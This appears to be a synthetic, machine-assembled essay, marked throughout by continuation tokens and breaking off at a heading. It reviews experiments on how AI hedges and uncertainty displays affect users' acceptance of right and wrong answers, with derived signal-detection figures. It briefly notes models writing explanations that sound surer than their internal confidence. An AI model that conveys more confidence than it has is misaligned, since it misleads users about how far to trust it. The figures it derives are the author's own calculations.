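In the version of the capitals game with accurate wording, Marvin hedged every wrong answer and no right one. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) instead assigned hedges at random, so a hedged answer was as likely to be right as any other. If people still judge the answers more accurately with these hedges, the improvement can't come from knowing which answers are hedged.

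### Eight medical questions

The researchers recruited the 404 participants online in the United States in September 2023, and each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One question was whether the US Food and Drug Administration has approved spironolactone, a drug for heart failure and high blood pressure, as a treatment for acne. The correct answer is no. The researchers chose questions that few laypeople could answer and that popular search engines did not answer directly. Participants could use any source.

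Three of the four groups also saw answers from "AI system A". These were lightly edited answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. The researchers picked four questions that Copilot had answered correctly and four that it had answered wrongly, so the 50% error rate does not measure how often Copilot was wrong in general.

A control group of 104 people saw all eight answers without hedges. For 92 people, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For another 94, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like". The remaining 114 people saw no AI answers. About 90% of the people in the two hedged groups later said they had noticed the hedges.

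Participants could sometimes spot an error from the answer itself. In Kim and colleagues' appendix, for example, Copilot denied that Benadryl contains more antihistamine than Rhinocort, but then explained that Benadryl is an antihistamine and Rhinocort is a steroid. When asked whether blood clots are a common side effect of the contraceptive pill Ocella, it answered "Yes" but called them a serious side effect, which does not mean they are common.

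Each hedge also replaced the "Yes" or "No" that opened the plain answer, so readers had to work out the verdict from the rest of the text. Without the "Yes", a reader of the Ocella answer might notice more easily that it never addressed the word "common". Some of the hedges' effect could therefore come from removing the "Yes" or "No".

### Less agreement and more correct answers

| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
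|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Correct final answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.03 | 2.10 |
| Willingness to rely on the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

People who never saw the AI's answers still matched them 58.4% of the time, so agreement doesn't always mean reliance. Seeing the answers without hedges raised agreement to 80.9%. First-person hedges reduced agreement to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, and both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges moved agreement and accuracy in the same directions, but those changes could be due to chance.

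The people without AI answers did at least as well as any other group, and they were faster than the control group. This is mostly because half of the AI's answers were wrong. The AI's answers also misled people without making them feel less sure. Participants in the control group rated their confidence in their final answers at 4.30 out of 5, compared with 4.22 in the group without AI, though the control group was ten points less accurate.

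### What participants thought the hedges meant

The researchers asked the 186 people in the hedged groups when and why the AI expressed uncertainty. Most (102) thought it had trouble with the particular question, for example because it had found no answer or conflicting ones. Ten thought the question itself was hard, and five took the hedge as encouragement to check. A few gave explanations that had little to do with the answer, such as that the AI was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human.

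Most participants therefore treated a hedge as information about whether that answer was correct, although it was not. This is a reasonable assumption to make about a speaker, and with only eight questions and no feedback, participants had little chance to discover that it was false.

People attributed the two kinds of hedge to somewhat different causes. Among those who saw impersonal hedges, 51.5% blamed poor or conflicting information or the difficulty of the question, compared with 41.3% of those who saw first-person hedges. People more often blamed the AI's limitations after first-person hedges (20.7%) than after impersonal ones (7.4%). This is consistent with Juanchich and colleagues' results on "I am uncertain" and "it is uncertain", since "I" attributes the uncertainty to the speaker.

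This may be why only first-person hedges made people less willing to rely on the AI in future. One participant complained that the AI was too non-committal to trust. The groups did not differ significantly in how competent, honest or human they rated the AI. A company that wanted to keep its users would have a reason to prefer "it's unclear" to "I'm not sure", even if "I'm not sure" led to more correct answers.

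The first-person and impersonal hedges differed in more than grammar. Some of the first-person hedges presented the answer as a guess ("I'm not sure, but I would guess"), while all the impersonal ones used "it seems like". Calling an answer a guess makes it sound weaker, with or without the first person.

### Did people get better at telling right from wrong?

Higher accuracy alone does not show that users are better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. When half of the answers are wrong, a user who accepts too many can become more accurate just by rejecting more.

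In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues split the results by whether the AI was right. Participants accepted the AI's answer if their final answer was correct when the AI was right or incorrect when it was wrong, so the split gives both acceptance rates. The paper does not report d' or c, so the last two columns below are calculated from its published estimates using the standard formulas.

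| Group and type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, unhedged | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, hedged | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedged | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

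Within the first-person group, a hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 points and of right answers by 3.0 points. The criterion became stricter but d' barely changed, so the larger drop for wrong answers is little evidence of selective caution. Acceptance of right answers was already above 90%, where a small change in percentage points corresponds to a fairly large shift along the bell curve, so a stricter criterion alone is enough to produce almost exactly these figures.

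Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect than first-person hedges when Kim and colleagues compared whole groups, but a larger effect when they compared hedged with unhedged answers within a group. Within the impersonal-hedge group, hedging lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 15.2 points and of right answers by 11.7 points. The criterion moved more than twice as far as it did with first-person hedges, and d' fell from 1.18 to 0.91.

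These numbers fit the hypothesis that hedges only move the criterion. Random hedges should also produce such numbers, because they can improve discrimination only if they lead people to consult another source, such as a search engine. Participants in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones, but the extra searches, if they happened, had little effect on d'.

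### The improvement in unhedged answers

Even when the AI's answer had no hedge, participants in the first-person group answered 73.6% of questions correctly, almost ten percentage points more than the control group. When the answer was hedged, they got 75.7% right, but the two-point difference was not statistically significant.

The first-person group was significantly more accurate than the control group, so Poelitz and colleagues are wrong about the groups when they cite the experiment as showing that hedges reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. Their claim is nearly right about the individual hedges.

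The most likely explanation is that hedges on some answers made people more careful with all of them. The first-person group accepted fewer of the wrong unhedged answers than the control group did, but also slightly more of the right ones (92.2% compared with 88.5%), which general distrust would not produce. Its d' for these answers was 1.26, compared with 0.76 in the control group. People who never saw the AI's answers separated right from wrong ones with a d' of 1.15, using only their own knowledge and searches. The AI's unhedged answers may have discouraged people from using their own knowledge and searching, and the occasional "I'm not sure" may have reminded them to do so.

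However, there is little direct evidence that people in the first-person group took more care. More of them said they had read the AI's linked sources (85.5% vs. 74.7% in the control group) or searched the internet (27.0% vs. 19.1%), but neither difference was significant. They also did not spend more time on the questions.

The first-person group accepted fewer wrong unhedged answers, which can't be explained by people taking the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. That would have led them to accept more unhedged answers, whether right or wrong. The impersonal group accepted more of the right unhedged answers than the control group but the same share of the wrong ones. Neither greater care nor contrast with the hedged answers would obviously produce this result.

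The groups may also have differed from the start. The researchers collected 656 responses and excluded 252, mostly for failing an attention check or giving the same answer to every question. They excluded people after assigning them to groups, so one group could have ended up with more careful people than another. Comparing hedged and unhedged answers from the same people avoids this problem.

### How reliable are the d' values?

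The published percentages are estimates from statistical models of what a typical participant would do on a typical question, and such estimates can be far from the raw data. For clicks on the AI's links, the estimates were 3% to 7% per group, while the actual figures were 31% to 35%.

The main results have the same problem. When half of the AI's answers are right, the share of right answers that people accept must equal their agreement rate plus their accuracy minus 50%. For unhedged answers in the first-person group, that gives 79.5 + 73.6 − 50 = 103%, which is impossible. The separate estimate of 92.2% is possible, but it comes from a model fitted to only four questions. The d' values are therefore approximate, and the difference between the control group's 0.76 and the first-person group's 1.26 is less certain than the significant difference in overall accuracy.

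The samples are also small. Each rate in the first-person group is based on about 184 judgments, so the 3-point fall for right answers amounts to about six judgments. Treating the judgments as independent gives the change in d' a standard error of roughly 0.2 in both hedged groups. The data are compatible with no change in either group, but also with a modest improvement from first-person hedges. When acceptance rates are high, d' is especially sensitive to small changes in them. If the impersonal group had accepted 92.8% of right unhedged answers instead of 94.8%, more than half of the apparent fall in d' would disappear.

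Differences between people also make discrimination harder to measure. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, advise researchers to combine data only from people with similar discrimination and criteria. But in Kim and colleagues' impersonal group, 50 of the 94 participants never clicked a link and 17 clicked at least one for every question. Rouder and Lu, in *An introduction to Bayesian hierarchical models*, show that ignoring differences between people makes their discrimination look worse than it is, however large the sample. Kim and colleagues' models allow for differences between participants and between questions, but they estimate each acceptance rate separately rather than estimating d'.

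Stanislaw and Todorov also point out that yes-or-no decisions can't show whether the bell curves for right and wrong answers are equally wide, as d' assumes. Testing this requires graded ratings. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each of the AI's answers on a 5-point scale, so their data could support a better test. The published averages show that confidence fell by 0.44 points after first-person hedges and 0.30 points after impersonal ones, but not whether it fell more for wrong answers.

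### The error rate at which a random hedge pays

A hedge that only makes people stricter can still improve their decisions if they were too ready to accept answers. Participants in this experiment were. When half of the answers are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion is c = 0, and the control group's was −0.82. Hedges moved people towards zero. With a more accurate model, the best criterion is lower:

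best c = ln(share wrong / share right) / d'

For a model that is wrong 5% of the time and a user with a d' of 1.26, this gives −2.3. Such a user should accept almost all the right answers and about 96% of the wrong ones, because errors are so rare that rejecting more answers would throw out more right ones than wrong ones. The same participants would already be too strict with this model, and hedges would make them even stricter.

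The acceptance rates within each group give an estimate of the error rate at which hedges stop helping. Let G be the fall in acceptance of wrong answers, which is the gain from a hedge, and L the fall in acceptance of right ones, which is the loss. If both mistakes are equally bad, a random hedge pays when

share wrong > L / (L + G)

For first-person hedges, this is 3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4), or about 26%. For impersonal hedges, it is 11.7 / (11.7 + 15.2), or about 43%. The table shows how many correct decisions people would gain or lose if the model hedged all 1,000 answers instead of none.

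| Share of answers that are wrong | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +27 | +18 |
| 20% | −7 | −63 |
| 9% | −20 | −93 |
| 5% | −24 | −104 |

The experiment's 50% error rate is above both thresholds, so hedges looked beneficial. Error rates tend to be lower in settings closer to ordinary use. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the AI summaries above Google's search results correctly answered 85% of a standard set of factual questions with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. Medical questions may be harder. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes a test in which a fifth of the answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic". A highly problematic answer is not the same as a wrong yes or no, but even a 20% error rate would be below the threshold for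 either kind of hedge.

The 26% threshold is especially uncertain because it depends on the 3-point loss, which has a standard error of about 3 points. The threshold would be 11% if the true loss were 1 point and 42% if it were 6 points. The thresholds also leave out any general increase in care. If a few first-person hedges make people judge unhedged answers more accurately, a model could benefit its users at any error rate by hedging occasionally. But people would probably stop paying attention to random hedges once they noticed that the hedged answers were usually right.

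### A model that is wrong 5% of the time

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 950 right and 50 wrong, and people respond as the first-person group did. Without hedges, they accept 876 of the right answers and reject 22 of the wrong ones, so they make 898 correct decisions. If the model begins every answer with "I'm not sure, but", they reject four more wrong answers but also 28 or 29 more right ones, and the total falls to 873. Someone who accepted every answer would make 950 correct decisions.

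This assumes that people would accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. But users might come to trust such an accurate model more, and its remaining errors might be harder to spot than an answer that contradicts itself about Benadryl.

Hedging every answer can be worthwhile if accepting an error is worse than rejecting a right answer. At a 5% error rate, first-person hedges would be worthwhile if an accepted error did about seven times as much harm as a rejected right answer. For impersonal hedges, the ratio is about 15. A ratio of seven is plausible for a drug dose. In the experiment, rejecting a right answer meant submitting a wrong one, but a real user can ask a pharmacist, and then a needless hedge wastes only the time it takes to ask. For the name of an actor in a film, spending even a minute checking may be worse than accepting the error.

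A model can also make its hedges do more good than harm by hedging wrong answers more often than right ones, because the balance depends on the error rate among the hedged answers alone. If 5% of all answers are wrong, and accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, first-person hedges help on balance once the model hedges its wrong answers about seven times as often as its right ones. More than 26% of the hedged answers are then wrong.

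*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often language models hedge without being asked. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. On that test, 64% of the hedged answers were wrong, enough for either kind of hedge to help on balance. But the questions were difficult, and the models got about 44% of them wrong. If a model that is wrong 5% of the time hedged at the same rates, about 90% of its hedged answers would be right, and neither kind of hedge would help on balance if trusting a wrong answer and doubting a right one did equal harm.

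## Do hedges help when they follow the model's confidence?

Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, so people couldn't use them to judge which answers to doubt. Hedges that follow a model's internal confidence can help with this if that confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In a study of 301 people in the United States, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers and colleagues estimated how much of this information would reach readers. Steyvers described two gaps in the university's announcement of the study (UC Irvine, 2025). The calibration gap is the mismatch between what models know and what people think the models know. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well models and people distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

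### What people learn from ordinary explanations

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, answered multiple-choice questions in ten subjects, including physics and world history. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered trivia questions. These had no lettered options to compare, so the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

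Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each was right, without seeing the model's confidence. 122 of the participants saw each answer with the default explanation, which the model wrote when simply asked to explain its answer. Their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who thought they knew a subject well were not noticeably better at judging the answers.

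On the multiple-choice questions, people also trusted the models far too much. The calibration error of their ratings was 0.26 for GPT-3.5 and 0.29 for PaLM 2, compared with 0.10 and 0.15 for the models' own confidence.

The size of this error depends on which questions the researchers chose. They wanted questions from every level of model confidence, so they included more hard ones than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, but 85% of a larger sample of 5,000. Someone who expected it to be right 80% of the time would be much too trusting on the selected questions and slightly too cautious on the larger sample. The AUC doesn't change just because right answers are more common, so it is a better guide to how people would do with a more accurate model. But it does vary with the mix of easy and hard questions. GPT-4o mini's confidence had an AUC of 0.85 on the larger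 sample and 0.78 on the selected questions.

### Wording and length

The other 179 participants read modified explanations. The researchers told each model to say it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". They also used three lengths, which made nine versions of each answer. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest versions gave only the answer and the confidence phrase, in about nine words. Each participant saw one version per question, and the versions appeared about equally often across participants.

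The wording strongly affected people's ratings for all three models. People trusted "sure" answers most, "somewhat sure" answers less, and "not sure" answers least.

People also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one. Adding a hundred words of reasoning after "I am not sure" could therefore undo part of the hedge's effect without helping readers judge the answer.

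Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two reasons why models write explanations that sound surer than their internal confidence warrants. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model that has already committed to an answer may also write whatever makes that answer look right.

The instruction to sound unsure changed the content of GPT-3.5's answers as well as the opening phrase. The model had to explain why it was not sure, so it made up reasons for doubt. One reason, in the long version of its answer about the colliding carts, was that two carts stuck together might move in different directions. The short version began by doubting the right answer, velocity, and ended by calling linear momentum correct. People who distrusted that answer may have been reacting to the contradiction rather than the hedge.

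### Matching the wording to the confidence

To estimate what would happen if the wording followed the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues applied a rule to the ratings they had already collected. Two cut-offs, θ₁ and θ₂, determine which wording fits a model confidence of p:

"not sure" if p ≤ θ₁

"somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂

"sure" if p > θ₂

For GPT-3.5, the cut-offs were 65% and 75%. For example, if the model was 60% confident in an answer, the researchers kept only the ratings from people who had read a "not sure" version. The three wordings were equally common, so this filtering left about one rating in three, or roughly 13 of each participant's 40.

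| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC: model confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC: people, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC: people, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error: model confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error: people, default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

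Wording matched to the model's confidence closed about two thirds of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o mini and a third for PaLM 2. The higher AUC is stronger evidence that hedges help than the lower calibration error is, because a general loss of trust could also lower calibration error.

The improvement does not depend on the invented doubts. In another experiment, with 81 people, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their default explanations to sound either more sure or less sure, which kept more of the original reasoning. After the same kind of filtering, the AUC was 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2.

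### Tuned cut-offs and inconsistent hedges

These figures come from a simulation. Every participant read a mixture of answers in which "not sure" was as likely to introduce a high-confidence answer as a low-confidence one, and the researchers later picked out the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. No participant saw a model whose hedges consistently followed its confidence.

The simulation was almost certain to show some improvement. People gave lower ratings to answers worded as "not sure", and the models were more often wrong when their confidence was low, so ratings will match correctness better if the analysis keeps only the cases where the wording matches the model's confidence. The simulation's main contribution is an estimate of how large the improvement could be.

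That estimate is probably too high, because the researchers tuned the cut-offs on the same ratings they used to measure the result. For each model, they searched for the pair of cut-offs that gave the best combination of AUC and calibration error. Averaged over all the pairs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 instead of 0.69, and the calibration error was 0.20 instead of 0.15. Only 52% of the pairs gave at least moderate evidence of a better AUC than default explanations. This average is pessimistic, since it includes pairs that no developer would choose, such as those that label nearly every answer "not sure". A developer who tuned the cut-offs on one group of users and applied them to another would probably get a result between this average and the tuned result.

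Three phrases also give less information than a percentage. If a model is perfectly calibrated and its confidence is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, its confidence has an AUC of 0.83. Converting that confidence to three phrases, with the cut-offs for GPT-4o mini (50% and 60%), lowers the AUC to 0.77. Some of the gap that remained after matching may therefore be due to the small number of phrases, and better readers couldn't have closed that part.

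Participants might have done better with a consistent model, because they could have learned to rely on its wording. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, one group worked with a simulated AI that had no systematic bias. People in that group at first accepted 72% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones. By the last ten of the 50 rounds, they accepted 90% and 18%, which raised d' from about 0.6 to 2.2. But that AI stated its confidence in numbers that were almost perfectly reliable, and people got feedback after every round.

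Even if it followed a consistent rule, a real model would sometimes say "I am sure" before a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues' game with Marvin suggests that a few such errors can do lasting damage. People may also stop paying attention to the wording once they have seen how often the model is right. Warren and colleagues found that confidence indicators affected people's impressions of a chatbot only until they learned whether its answer was right.

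In UC Irvine's announcement, Steyvers suggested training models to give explanations that help users tell fact from fiction. His study is a reason to try this, but it changed only the prompts and did not involve training a model.

### Better doubts, same answers

Participants with multiple-choice questions also chose their own answer after rating the model's. They were right about as often as the models (51% versus 52% for GPT-3.5, and 45% versus 47% for PaLM 2). When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases with matched wording, people's ratings improved but their own answers did not.

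Participants tended to reject the model's answer when it was more likely to be wrong. They departed from it 18% of the time, and in those cases the model was right only 39% of the time, compared with about half the time overall. But the answers they chose instead were right only 33% of the time. That was still better than choosing at random among the other three options, which would have been right about 20% of the time, since one of the three was correct in 61% of these cases. Participants knew something about the questions, but less than the model did, even on questions where it did worse than usual.

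For someone who knows nothing about a four-option question, the model's answer is the best choice even when it is probably wrong. If the model is 30% confident, the other three options have an average chance of only 23% of being right. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer arrives at the right one. Kim and colleagues' participants answered yes-or-no questions, so doubt could improve their answers more easily.

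Poelitz and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy. Showing people the AI's confidence scores made them more likely to accept its high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

Better discrimination is more valuable to a user who can look things up. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are wrong and the user has time to check the 30 they trust least. If trust in right and in wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width, the user would catch about 18 errors with GPT-3.5's default explanations, compared with 15 by checking at random. They would catch 21 with matched wording and 23 using the model's own confidence. Matched wording's gain of three errors over the default is modest, but the wording takes no extra effort to read.

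### Medium uncertainty in a word game

Xu, Song and Lee did find that the wording of uncertainty improved people's performance. Their 156 participants played Codenames, a game in which players guess which words on a board a clue refers to, with help from a simulated language model. The model expressed low, medium or high uncertainty, in phrases ranging from "I'm sure that" to "It could be". Participants trusted the model most, were most satisfied and performed best when it expressed medium uncertainty.

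Medium uncertainty had the best results whether or not the AI was accurate, so this study isn't good evidence that moderate hedges help people spot errors. If medium uncertainty had helped people tell good suggestions from bad ones, they should have trusted an accurate AI more and an inaccurate one less. Each group also saw only one level of uncertainty, so the wording couldn't show which suggestions were wrong. Rathi and colleagues cite the study for its finding that medium uncertainty increases trust, but more trust is a benefit only if the AI deserves it.

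The better performance may instead come from a better criterion for accepting suggestions. Players might stop thinking for themselves when they read "I'm sure", and might ignore good suggestions that are strongly hedged. Codenames requires only everyday vocabulary, so players who doubted a suggestion could often find a better one, unlike people facing an unfamiliar physics question. Xu and colleagues recommend balanced expressions of uncertainty but put accuracy first, especially when the task is hard or the AI is weak.

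### When the model's confidence is a poor guide

A 2026 experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, with 210 people in Britain, went further than filtering by showing some participants hedges that reflected a model's own uncertainty. Participants followed recorded games in which a person told GPT-4.1 which of 24 puzzle pieces to place. After each placement, they said whether they would accept it or step in, for instance by undoing it or asking the AI to explain.

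One group read the AI's messages plus a precise description of the chosen piece. A second group read the same text, with hedges on about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. Only someone who already knows the correct piece can place hedges this way.

For a third group, the hedges followed the model's uncertainty. The researchers separately asked GPT-4.1 how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one. They added a hedge if the model's probabilities were spread over the pieces more widely than a set cut-off, which they chose so that about half of its placements would be hedged.

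The acceptance rates in the table are the published averages. The other columns follow from them, given that 36% of the placements were right.

| Message | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | d' | c | Good decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 79% | 57% | 0.61 | −0.49 | 56 |
| With hedges only on wrong placements | 74% | 36% | 0.98 | −0.14 | 67 |
| With hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.13 | 54 |

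Both kinds of hedge moved people's criterion by almost exactly the same amount. The AI also seemed about equally confident with either kind, with average ratings of 59 and 57 out of 100, compared with 86 for descriptions alone. But relative to descriptions alone, discrimination rose with the perfectly targeted hedges and fell with the others, though the fall could be due to chance. The difference in discrimination between the two hedged groups is statistically significant.

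The hedges based on GPT-4.1's uncertainty failed because that uncertainty barely predicted its errors in the experiment. The model's confidence had an AUC of 0.65 over all the recorded placements, but only 0.5, no better than chance, over those in the experiment, which came from the first two puzzles of each game. Of the placements with a hedge, 69% were wrong, hardly more than the 64% of all placements. When a correct placement had a hedge, 49% of people accepted the placement, compared with 87% of those who read the same message without the hedge.

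People who saw perfectly targeted hedges accepted 37% of the errors that had no hedge, compared with 51% for people who saw only descriptions. Kim and colleagues' first-person hedges also seemed to make people more careful. With hedges based on the model's uncertainty, acceptance of unhedged errors instead rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as reassurance. These comparisons are exploratory, so both patterns may be due to chance.

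The participants watched recordings and could not ask the AI anything, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to these hedges in a live conversation. It also used a model from 2025. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the games with GPT-5.5, its uncertainty distinguished wrong placements from right ones better, with an AUC of 0.66 compared with 0.55 for GPT-4.1 on the same measure. They did not test whether hedges based on GPT-5.5's uncertainty would work better with people.

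## Do hedges make people check, or only trust less?

Even hedges that are only weakly related to a model's errors can help users find those errors by prompting them to check another source. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment reported searching more often after hedged answers, though this had little effect on how well they told right answers from wrong ones. To catch an error this way, users need time, a source that does not repeat the model's mistake, and enough understanding to judge what they find.

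### How good a check has to be

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a user checks some of its answers, always goes with the result of the check, and accepts the rest. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people without AI answered 74% of the questions correctly using their own knowledge and searches, so 74% is a realistic accuracy for a layperson's check on a hard question. The table shows the number of good decisions per 100 answers when hedges lead the user to check 30 of them. The skilled hedges are the ones from the earlier example, where 15 of the 30 hedged answers are wrong.

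| | Checks right 74% of the time | Checks right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 80 | 80 |
| Check 30 answers hedged at random | 78 | 83 |
| Check 30 answers hedged with skill | 87 | 92 |

Random hedges help the user whose checks are 90% accurate, even though they carry no information. They harm the other user, whose checks are less reliable than the model. That user could avoid the loss by overruling the model only when the evidence against it is strong.

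As models improve, random hedges become harder to justify in this way. If a model is right 95% of the time, random hedges help only users whose checks are right more than 95% of the time. Skilled hedges can help users whose checks are less accurate, because they prompt users to check answers that are less reliable than the rest.

### Marks on the answer, its steps or its words

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) recorded whether people checked a model's answers. They gave 192 Americans who did not work in medicine eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, along with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could check each answer by following its links or using a Google search panel next to it.

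One group of 48 saw only the answers. The other three groups saw the same answers with the model's uncertainty shown as scores and colours rather than hedges. One saw a single percentage and a red bar for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last saw individual words shaded red according to how low a probability the model had assigned them while generating the answer. A word with a 60% probability had an uncertainty of 40%.

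The last two columns of the table follow from the published agreement and accuracy rates, given that half of the AI's answers were right.

| Uncertainty shown for | Same answer as the AI | Correct final answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 83% | 52% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 77% | 54% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 82% | 52% |
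| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 88% | 58% |

Shading individual words to signal uncertainty made people agree with the AI significantly more often. They accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, so their ability to tell the two apart (d') stayed at roughly 0.9. The shading made them more lenient, when a warning should make people more cautious. Perhaps the unshaded words looked safe by comparison. Word probabilities are also a poor guide to truth, since a model can split probability between "doctor" and "physician" when the choice is only a matter of style.

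The diagram of reasoning steps reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link for 32% of the answers and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group without marks. They didn't agree with the AI any more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people studied the diagram instead of looking for outside evidence. One participant saw no need to verify because the AI had already summarised the key information.

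Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Villavicencio and colleagues conclude that checking does not ensure better answers to hard questions, and mention a participant who reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident but got only half of the questions right. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because none of the displays made people check significantly more. It does suggest that the checks people skipped would have improved accuracy little, since the group with the diagram checked far less and was only one percentage point less accurate.

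The three displays differed in more than where they marked uncertainty. The whole-answer and step-level scores were numbers the model generated when prompted, while the shading came from its word probabilities. A diagram also takes longer to study than a bar. The researchers did not select the scores for quality, so the marks may have had little to do with the errors. Better scores could have had different effects.

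### Doubt with nothing to consult

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, asked participants not to use outside sources, so a warning could only make them think again. The 400 American participants each answered two five-option logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice on a logic question was right or wrong, so the results don't depend on GPT-4o's error rate.

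One group saw the plain advice. A second group saw advice that always ended with the same disclaimer, which began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw improbable words highlighted in red or pink. A fourth saw an argument that never stated its conclusion, so participants had to work out which answer it supported.

The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The acceptance rates come from the published results, and d' and c are calculated from those rates.

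| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Without a stated conclusion | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Highlighting reduced overreliance by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant change. It also reduced the use of right advice by 14 points, though that fall could be due to chance. If both estimates are accurate, highlighting made users less willing to accept advice in general but barely better at telling right advice from wrong.

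The downside of highlighting was clearer with the jars. It reduced the share of people who fully adopted good advice from 47% to 30%, a significant drop, while full adoption of bad advice fell from 32% to 23%. When the advice left out the final calculation, the share who moved their estimate at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%. Some people may have decided that finishing the sum wasn't worth the effort.

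Bo and colleagues measure what they call appropriate reliance by dividing the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved this ratio, and only on the logic questions, where it rose from 1.17 to 1.62. However, the ratio can also rise when people just become stricter about accepting advice. In the first section's example, where only the criterion shifts, it would rise from 1.3 to 1.9.

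The disclaimer probably did more than make people less willing to follow advice, because those who saw it followed correct advice at least as often as those who didn't. But each group made only about 170 decisions in this analysis, so the standard error of a difference in d' between two groups is roughly 0.3. Bo and colleagues also tested several measures without correcting for the number of tests, and the benefit did not appear with the jars. They warn that people may stop noticing a fixed disclaimer over time.

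A small experiment with actual hedges found no benefit. In *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen and Do gave Vietnamese undergraduates an English reading question with four options and an AI response that argued for a wrong one. Of the 49 students who read an assertive version, 45% answered correctly, compared with 30% of the 30 who read a version full of phrases such as "perhaps" and "not fully certain".

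The 15-point difference is not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36 points worse with hedges to 7 points better, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but little else. It used a single question, and the AI was always wrong, so it can't measure whether hedges help people tell right answers from wrong ones. With four options, students who distrusted the AI's choice still had to find the right one among the other three, as in Steyvers and colleagues' study. Nguyen and Do suggest, but did not test, that hesitant language may make an AI seem modest and therefore trustworthy. People in the larger experiments nearly always trusted hedged answers less.

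### A source one click away

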